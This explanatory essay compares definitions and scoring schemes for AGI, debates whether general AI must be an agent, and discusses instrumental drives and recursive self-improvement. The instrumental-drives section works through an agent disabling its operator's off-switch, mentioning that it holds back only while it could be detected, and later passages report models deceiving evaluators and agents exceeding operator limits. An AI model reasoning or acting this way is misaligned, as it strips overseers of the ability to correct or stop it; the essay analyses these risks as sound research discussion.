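Above the first level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that is Competent at translating from Finnish has to match the average person who can do so, which is far beyond what most people can do. A system's general level is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises this verdict as "Competent" narrow AI, but Morris and colleagues used that rating only for the models' stronger tasks.

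Morris and colleagues think the Competent level of this scale best matches what most people have meant by AGI, including Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. They place OpenAI's charter definition at the Virtuoso level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses the Competent level, and predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. On this view, a machine reaches the human level when its weaker abilities catch up, and by then its average ability may be well above a person's.

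Autonomy has a separate scale of six steps, from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to give them less. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, an examiner would want a learner to take the driving test in a car without automation. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes a high degree of autonomy in its definition of AGI.

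Morris and colleagues did not provide a benchmark or specify which tasks it should include and how many a system must pass. They expect the required proportion to be very high, but probably below 100% because people also do better at some tasks than others. The exact proportion can greatly change a system's rating. For example, on a benchmark of 100 tasks, a system might beat 99% of skilled adults at 90 tasks and fail the other ten completely. If the testers require 90% of tasks, the system is a Virtuoso AGI. If they require 95%, it does not even count as Emerging, because an unskilled person would do better on too many tasks.

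This happens because the scale has five grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality instead, one of which requires an agent to operate successfully in most human cognitive domains. That would describe the uneven system better, though someone would still have to decide where one domain ends and the next begins.

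Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has. Morris and colleagues say that testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To show that a system has reached a level, they would let testers keep adding tasks until any remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice. How testers use the system also affects the result. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but thought that many users would get only Competent results because they struggled to write good instructions.

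### DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy

In March 2026, DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out in more detail which abilities to test. It uses research from psychology and neuroscience to divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and the one on levels, although his earlier measure of universal intelligence did not refer to people.

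In their procedure, the system first does many tasks for each faculty. Its developers must not see the tasks beforehand, and an independent party must check them. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentages instead of one score.

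In 2023, Morris and colleagues compared a system only with people who had the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues instead want a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. The difference is largest for specialised knowledge. A model could answer medical questions better than nearly everyone in the representative sample, which would contain few doctors, and still do much worse than an average doctor.

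Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but it understates how well the system does overall, because most people would be below the median in at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. They are related, so the true share is higher, but it must still be well below half.

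Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would make a system an AGI. They say that a system that falls behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, and that one that beats 99% of people in all ten would call for further scrutiny. Their three example profiles are hypothetical, because much of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition still lacks good tests. Testers also have to combine several abilities into a score for each faculty. Memory, for instance, includes both general knowledge and the recall of particular events, so a model that has encyclopedic knowledge but forgets everything its users told it the day before could get an average memory score.

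### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. It bases the score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

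The evidence for the theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables that explain the correlations among many measurements. Researchers give many people a variety of mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and scores on some tests are especially closely correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, probably also knows a lot of history, but may be slow at spotting matching symbols. Psychologists infer a hierarchy of abilities from these patterns. Many narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, are at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed are above them, and the general factor, g, is at the top. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the designers of almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory, explicitly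 or implicitly, since about 2000.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of the broad abilities and give each a maximum of ten points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
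| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
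| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. More than half of the 30-point improvement between them came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store new long-term memories to any useful extent, and both frequently made up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the lack of memory to amnesia, because a model has to learn the context again in every interaction.

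In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores for only these two models. The scores are therefore more than a year behind the technology and cannot show whether newer models still have the same gaps. Other people could produce their own scores, since the definition is a list of tasks graded by hand, not a fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders might disagree. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

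The "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would have an unusual range of knowledge and skills. The sample questions cover the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council, the stance of figures in Greek sculpture and the ability to keep a musical beat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, and that a college degree would not be enough. Many graduates would presumably score lower, but the definition would not treat this as a lack of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing measures of this type lack robust comparisons with actual human performance.

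Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical ability and specialised professional knowledge from their definition of AGI. They also separate AGI from economic value, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. A product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for a machine that makes human labour obsolete, including manual labour, which is close to the "high-level machine intelligence" in surveys of AI researchers. Nilsson's employment test is therefore closer to Replacement AI than to their AGI.

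### Combining the ten scores

Adding up points lets strength in one domain compensate for failure in another. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

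The geometric mean is not an obvious improvement. If the score in the weakest domain rises from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean rises from 0% to 63%, although the system is hardly more useful. The harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, rises only to 9%. The choice of average can therefore affect the overall score more than a large change in ability does.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single average. He starts from a formula that includes all of them:

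M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores as fractions of full marks, and p controls how far strong domains can compensate for weak ones. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p becomes very negative it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 gets 24% by this method and GPT-4 gets 7%. (He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, a point higher than the published total.)

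GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation stable. Replacing zeros with one thousandth would give a geometric mean of about 31%, and one billionth would give about 8%. The choice of replacement value affects the final score much less, since using an exact zero would lower it only from 24% to about 22%. The range of p has a larger effect. A system with a zero scores almost nothing for negative values of p, which make up half the range, and averaging only from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 46%.

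Fourati supports the 24% figure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on the second version of ARC-AGI, where two configurations scored about 18% and 10%. For GPT-4 he uses a different benchmark, on which it scored about 6%. This is weak support, because a percentage of solved puzzles has no reason to equal an average of ten abilities, and because he compares only two models, each on a different test.

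His better argument is that mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting memory, so a complete failure in one could limit everything else. Human cases suggest this is true of some activities but not others. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life. A high total would reflect how well such a person reasons, but a score that drops sharply when one ability is missing would better reflect whether he could hold a job.

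### Human tests applied to machines

It is also doubtful whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines. In a chapter published by the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that the results can be misleading for AI because the tests were designed to distinguish between people or to judge a person's fitness for something. Their designers can leave out whatever nearly every adult can do, and they can rely on correlations between human abilities. For example, someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory in general, but a simple program can reverse a list of a million digits without being able to follow a conversation.

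Correlations between the abilities of different AI systems would not settle whether the systems have a general ability like g. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many narrow programs. With more hardware, it would improve at many tasks at once, so its scores would rise together even though it could not solve an unfamiliar type of problem. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between AI systems' abilities and the amount of computation used to train them. This could be evidence of such an ability, but it would also be expected if the systems had separate skills that all benefit from more computation.

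Morris and colleagues had said that researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before including them in an AGI benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many narrow abilities directly, which makes it harder for a system to use one ability to compensate for weakness in another. They consider solving a particular set of questions usually necessary for having an ability, but not sufficient, and they recommend rewording questions in case a developer trained the model on them. They also acknowledge that their list of abilities is incomplete, that their examples are specific to English, and that other weights would be reasonable.

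These precautions make the tests harder to pass by memorising answers, but they do not show that ten abilities identified from differences between people are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities. Burnell and colleagues, who have a similar list, concede that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI and that AI may have others that people lack. Even if the underlying theory does not apply to machines, the tests are still useful because they can identify specific things that people do easily and a machine cannot.

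The disagreement affects how a model's memory should be judged. Many developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long inputs or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They argue that long inputs are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context, and that looking up facts doesn't replace learning from experience. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, as long as the people in the comparison have the same tools. They admit that searching the internet would spoil a test of what a model remembers. If a model with a database could reliably recall a conversation from three weeks ago and use what it had learned, anyone who holds that only capabilities count would find it hard to deny that the system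 had a memory.

### One uneven system under each definition

Suppose a system gets full marks in nine of the ten Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains and outperforms 99% of skilled adults at any desk task it can finish within a day. It remembers nothing from one day to the next and has no body.

| Definition | Result | Main reason or open choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Passes for some jobs | It could work as a proofreader, but not as a dishwasher or as a counsellor who sees the same couple for months |
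| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Whether manual work counts, and how much desk work depends on remembering earlier days |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Probably does not qualify | It would lose track of a task that lasted for weeks |
| Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues | Anywhere from below Emerging to Virtuoso AGI | How many tasks need lasting memory, and how many a system may fail |
| Cognitive taxonomy, by Burnell and colleagues | A profile with no overall verdict | Whether testers combine the recall of recent events with general knowledge |
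| Cattell-Horn-Carroll score, by Hendrycks and colleagues | 90%, so not yet AGI | All ten domains have equal weight, and only 100% counts as AGI |
| Coherence-based score, by Fourati | About 38% | The range of averages, and to a lesser extent the value substituted for zero |

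## Whether AGI has to be an agent

Some definitions of AGI require agency and others don't, so they differ on whether to include a system that could answer any question as well as a leading expert but did nothing else. Such a system would be very general, but someone else would have to carry out its plans. Whether AGI must be an agent also affects arguments about safety, since most fears about AGI concern machines that act on goals.

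### Agency, autonomy, consciousness and desire

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and says that a system can have more or less of each. Agency here means choosing actions over time to achieve a goal, intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and affordances are the actions open to the system. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot act on the world.

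Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to predict text does not have it, according to Bengio and colleagues. But developers usually go on to train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Even without that training, a user can write a goal into the prompt, and the model will produce what a person with that goal might have written. Bengio and colleagues add that pursuing a goal requires some lasting record of the goal.

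*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy, the freedom to act without human direction or approval, as a design decision. It describes five ways that the same agent, with the same model, tools and request, could involve the user. A very capable agent may stop regularly for feedback, while a much weaker one may complete a simple task alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for use inside a large company, similarly grades each agent once for its capability and once for what it is permitted to do. The capability grade limits the permission grade but does not determine it.

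Other writers use "autonomy" to mean an ability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines it as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without supervision or correction. It also quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside control. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a self-driving car that goes wherever its owner asks is not autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, which cannot show how much freedom a developer has given an agent.

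None of these definitions mentions consciousness. A chess program chooses moves because they lead to a win, whether or not losing feels like anything to it. People use "desire" both for a felt longing and for any tendency to pursue something, and only the second sense is part of agency. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) speaks of "agentic levels" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency". The levels rise as decisions shift from the user and the developer's code to the system.

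### Which definitions require agency

| Definition | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Required, because the score depends on the rewards that a system's actions earn | Not mentioned |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Required | Required, as "autonomous self-control" |
| OpenAI's charter | Required in practice | Required, as "highly autonomous" |
| Gubrud | Needed for some of his example jobs | Not mentioned |
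| Chollet | Not required, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 call for it | Not mentioned |
| Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues | Not a condition | Graded on a separate scale |
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll score, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Not a condition | Not a condition |

Legg and Hutter use "agent" so broadly that a question-answering program could take their test if its answers counted as actions. But to get a high score, it would often have to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later, in many unfamiliar environments. A high score would therefore be good evidence of agency during the test, but it would not show that the system had any goal afterwards.

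OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" refers to working without supervision, but it also implies agency. A system cannot do most paid work unsupervised unless it can adjust its actions to get the intended result.

Levels of AGI grades autonomy separately, but a benchmark based on the scale might still include tasks that only an agent could complete. The imagined question-answerer could pass if testers asked for a plan to reorganise a hospital's appointments, but it would fail if they asked it to carry out the reorganisation over three months. The same ambiguity affects every definition that refers to "tasks". Whether AGI has to be an agent therefore depends on whether the definition requires it to carry out long tasks itself or only to give good answers.

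### The argument that general competence leads to agency

People who define AGI without agency may still find that they cannot build a useful AGI without it. Many valuable tasks are too long to plan fully in advance. Someone organising a conference, for example, has to respond when the venue cancels or a speaker falls ill. A system that only answers questions could give excellent advice about either problem, but a person would have to notice it, ask about it and act on the answer.

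Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that developers could avoid the dangers of agents by building "tool" AI. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and has no goal that tricking the driver into taking it would serve. He thought people should expect AGI to work the same way.

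The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will replace tools with agents because agents are more useful, and that agents will also become more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument is that waiting for human approval slows a program down. Suppose a program takes ten seconds to propose a decision and a person takes another ten to approve it. Removing the person would double the speed. If a later version of the program needs only one second, removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast, so the incentive to remove the person grows as the program improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later, players mainly chose between the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams were increasingly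 losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

He also points out that customers usually want the result rather than the advice. A driver uses directions to get somewhere, and would often prefer the car to drive the whole way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are trying to make AIs agentic because users want it. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers intend this.

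The other half of Branwen's argument is that choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that researchers can stop early, or redirect towards the most uncertain question, often needs fewer patients than a trial with a fixed design. A program that selects its own training data can benefit in the same way. Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and only give advice, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares only the best possible performance of each, and doesn't consider what happens if the agent has the wrong goal.

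Branwen also uses "action" very broadly, to include a neural network's choice of which parts of an image to examine closely. That choice can make a network much better at recognising images without giving it any preference about what happens in the world. Much of his evidence therefore shows that selective computation is useful, which is compatible with building a powerful tool.

*Tools want to become agents* argues instead that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI may be more valuable than the person's other resources, such as money and energy. This could happen without deception, and without the AI preferring that anyone follow the plan. But the person could still refuse, or ask only for plans that leave the AI out.

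The economic argument is the strongest of these. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of accidents could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to build them to persist. This is a good reason to expect companies to build general agents, but it does not show that a general system must be an agent.

### Proposals for general intelligence without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that researchers had wrongly pictured advanced AI as a single mind with goals. It proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each provide a service, such as translation or engineering design, and some provide the service of developing new services. The whole collection would be general because it could produce a system for almost any task people wanted done. Some of those systems might be agents, but the collection would not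 need a general agent to run it.

Drexler's best example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, since any of these can come up in a text, but its only task would still be to translate. He concludes that a system can have very broad knowledge without having broad goals.

The AI industry has since moved away from the many specialised systems Drexler expected. Companies now train single models to do many kinds of work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman says OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". This counts against Drexler's expectation about how companies would organise AI, but it counts less against his argument about goals, because one model can still do a separate, limited task each time, such as translating a letter for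 one customer and checking a bridge design for another.

A harder case for Drexler is a customer whose goal has no natural limit, such as making as much money as possible. He himself warns about a system with internet access that is told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid to bring the price down. Drexler claims that nearly all practical tasks can have limits, but he doesn't claim that everyone will set them.

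Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes withholding goals more systematically. His group's "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories about the causes of what people have observed, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

Suppose, for example, that someone asks whether a new drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The world model gives a 70% probability to a theory on which the drug works nine times out of ten, and a 30% probability to a theory on which it works twice out of ten. The inference machine combines them:

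0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The only correct output is 69%, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. It would also keep no memory between questions. Predictions can still influence events, as when a forecast affects an election, so users could ask about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the forecast. In practice, a neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues accept that handling the resulting errors is an important part of their research plan.

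They also explain how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The user could ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A simple program could automate these steps. They propose that another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the probability that each answer would cause harm, and block the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. They say that laws and international agreements would also be necessary, because technical measures alone would not prevent misuse.

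Branwen and Bengio disagree mainly about whether a system has to act in order to learn well. Bengio and colleagues argue that good probability estimates are enough to design useful experiments, which people could carry out. If so, a non-agent could have most of the advantages of choosing its own data, though it would have to wait for the results. Branwen's argument about intelligence would then largely reduce to his argument about speed. The answer depends on how well a system like the Scientist AI works once someone builds it at scale, so a definition can't settle it.

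In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Under this definition, developers could avoid building AGI by leaving out one of the three. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties would be more useful but also riskier. Aguirre admits that relying on human experts with such tools would delay some medical cures, but he thinks the delay is worth accepting.

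Aguirre's account makes it easy to say what a safer alternative would lack. But if autonomy means permission, then, oddly, a company could turn an AGI into a tool by requiring a person to approve each action, and turn it back by dropping the requirement, without changing the model. Morris and colleagues avoid this by leaving autonomy out of their levels. Aguirre seems to have ability in mind as well, since he counts long-range planning as part of autonomy. A capable model still has that ability while it waits for approval, unlike a model that cannot plan more than an hour ahead.

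### From intelligence to domination

Critics often say that fears of AGI rest on a mistaken idea of the mind. The journalist Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, describes the reasoning behind these fears as a chain of assumptions: intelligence implies the ability to form goals, goals imply agency, agency implies will, and will implies the possibility of domination. He attributes the chain to a Western philosophical tradition that treats intelligence as a property of an individual mind, and contrasts it with Chinese and Indian traditions in which knowledge depends more on relationships and context. But where the assumptions came from does not show whether they are true, so each has to be examined separately.

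Intelligence does not imply goals. Drexler's translator and the Scientist AI are both designs for very capable systems with no goals beyond answering the question they are given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no restriction on what its final goals could be, and Drexler points out that the possible goals include small, limited ones. But intelligence makes goals easy to add, because if a model understands what people do to achieve their aims, one sentence of instructions is enough to make it pursue an aim.

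To have agency, a system also needs a way to act on its goal. A chess program with no way to send its moves has the goal of winning but cannot act on it. Once connected to an online game, it has agency, but only on the chessboard. How far a system can act on its goal depends on the actions available to it (its affordances), and people decide most of those when they give it an internet connection, a bank account or a robot.

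Agency does not imply will in the sense of conscious wanting, as the chess program illustrates. But a sufficiently strong form of agency includes will in the sense of holding to a goal for a long time and finding new ways around obstacles. Krikke argues that it is a mistake to infer that a model wants power because it finds a clever way to get reward. This argument applies only to will in the first sense.

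Finally, most strong-willed people never dominate anybody. They may have no interest in it, lack the means, or gain more by cooperating. Bengio and colleagues compare this with relations between countries, where peace is more stable if neither side could be sure of winning a war. They worry that no such balance would exist between humans and a far more capable AI with the goal of preserving itself. The danger at this link therefore comes from an imbalance of power and a conflict of goals occurring together.

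Not every step in the chain implies the next. But the case for worrying about powerful agents does not need every step, because goals can lead an agent to seek power whether or not it has a will.

### Instrumental drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same subgoals. Bengio and colleagues, who draw on his work, explain that self-preservation, control over the environment, knowledge and self-improvement are useful for achieving almost any goal. Bostrom gave a similar list, which includes acquiring resources and preventing changes to the system's own goals. Researchers call these subgoals instrumental because the system pursues them to achieve other goals.

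A simple calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a long construction project. It estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 20% chance if its operator switches it off. There is a 10% chance that the operator will do so. If the agent leaves the switch alone, the overall chance of success is:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

If it disables the switch, the chance is 0.90. An agent that chooses the action with the better chance will disable the switch. It only has to compare how its actions would affect its goal, which does not require fear of death, resentment of the operator or any other feeling.

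The argument holds only if the agent knows about the switch, can disable it and cares about the result far enough into the future. Disabling the switch must also lose the agent less than the seven percentage points it gains. If the attempt would probably lead the operator to cancel the whole project, the agent would do better to leave the switch alone, but only while the operator could detect the attempt.

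Drexler's main objection is that the argument applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation program gains nothing by acquiring resources or surviving beyond the current sentence, and engineers who optimise it for speed will remove any tendency to do either. This is a serious limit on the argument, but a goal with a narrow subject can still be open-ended. Drexler cites Marvin Minsky's observation that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The task therefore also needs a limit on time and resources. Commercial demand for agents that work for weeks, or manage a business indefinitely, encourages developers to loosen such limits.

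He also objects to the assumption that a system trained with rewards will seek rewards. In reinforcement learning, developers use rewards to adjust a program's behaviour, and the finished program need not represent them or try to get more. Bengio and colleagues partly agree, since they describe systems that behave correctly throughout training but learn a goal their developers didn't intend. The two accounts support different attitudes to risk, but both imply that knowing how a system was trained is not enough to know its goals.

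A third objection is to the word "drive". Drexler notes that the world economy also acquires resources, improves technology and preserves itself, although nobody thinks it has a will. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. Many separate incentives can give a market these tendencies without the market planning anything. He is right that a tendency of a whole system is not evidence of a single agent behind it. In the construction example, however, one system compares plans and selects the one that keeps it running.

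Krikke's distinction between optimisation and desire, by contrast, does not weaken the argument. He accepts that models sometimes deceive their evaluators because deception helps them get reward, and says this requires no preferences. Omohundro's conclusion is about behaviour, so it would matter just as much to someone trying to switch off a machine that had no desires. Krikke also recommends better training objectives, outside audits and legal liability, which are sensible responses to the same problem.

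### The agents of 2026

Some of these claims can be checked against the AI agents in use in 2026. Brockman describes a shift from chat to agents that book tickets, write software and do other work for their users. He says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse, whereas earlier agents mostly needed a purpose-built connection to each program. Astra can therefore take many more kinds of action than a chatbot, even when both run on similar models.

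These agents also keep notes as they work. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman says this simple method of remembering has worked surprisingly well, whereas two years earlier his company would have expected to need much longer inputs. The notes provide a lasting record of the goal and of progress towards it, which Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave out of the Scientist AI. A model together with its notes and tools can therefore have agency, even if the model alone has little.

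Such systems have agency because they choose actions over many steps, respond to what happens and work towards a result. Astra's planning in the ARC-AGI-3 games is also evidence of agency. AI is no longer limited to producing text in response to questions.

Some agents have gone beyond the limits their operators set, most prominently in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent might do this because it pursues its task by any available means, as Omohundro's argument would predict. It might also have misunderstood the limits, or be imitating people in its training data, who often get round rules and try to preserve themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the circumstances. If an agent resists being switched off only when that would stop it from finishing its task, it is probably treating survival as a means. If it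 resists just as often after finishing the task, imitation or a separate goal of survival becomes more likely.

It is also unclear from the agents' conduct whether they have goals that last beyond the tasks people give them, or whether they are conscious. Their conduct doesn't show that generality requires agency, either. Language models could already write, translate and program to some extent when people used them mainly as chatbots. Agency lets them finish a wider range of work, which matters a great deal under OpenAI's definition and much less under a definition based on separate tests of mental ability.

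The success of these agents has not settled how much autonomy they should have. Brockman presents AI as a tool and says people must always keep oversight and control of it. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous" systems, which is consistent with his view only if the phrase refers to what a system could do without supervision, not what its operators allow it to do.

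## Recursive self-improvement and the argument for an intelligence explosion

The Dartmouth proposal made self-improvement a research topic, and Omohundro later counted it among the subgoals that very different AI systems would develop. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement increases the capacity to make the next. If returns to research stayed high enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion, in which capability grows faster and faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term, and perhaps with inventing it in 2001, but criticises its inconsistent use. Some people apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, such as machine tools used to make better machine tools, and this definition covers almost every technology.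 Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

### A definition, a route and a consequence

Self-improvement can be part of the definition of AGI, a way to build it, or something that happens once it exists. One definition, based on research automation, counts a system as AGI if it can do the work of the people who develop AI. Cunningham and colleagues give a precise version of this condition, which they call "R&D automatability" rather than AGI. It requires AI to be able to make technical improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.

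A company could use its own research records to check whether a system meets such a definition, which is an advantage over most definitions in use. But the definition is also narrow, because a system could invent better training methods and still be unable to run a school. Conversely, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll definition leaves out specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100% without being able to do AI research. Defining AGI by research automation makes it true by definition that AGI can improve AI, but leaves open how fast it can do so.

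Yudkowsky proposed "seed AI" as a route to AGI that would not require its designers to know how to build a general intelligence. They would build a more limited program that understood its own design well enough to improve it, and the program would become general over many rounds of revision. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that Yudkowsky required such a program to improve its ability to improve itself, as well as its performance. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, does not meet this condition because its learning method stayed the same. If seed AI worked, a program that met no definition of AGI could soon become an AGI.

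The best-known argument treats self-improvement as a consequence of general intelligence.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good had been making versions of the argument since at least 1959. Good (1962) proposed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to advance explosively at that point, far faster than it ever had.

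His 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, contains the passage that later writers usually quote. Its argument has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
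4. Each better machine could in turn design a better one.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. He opened the article by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

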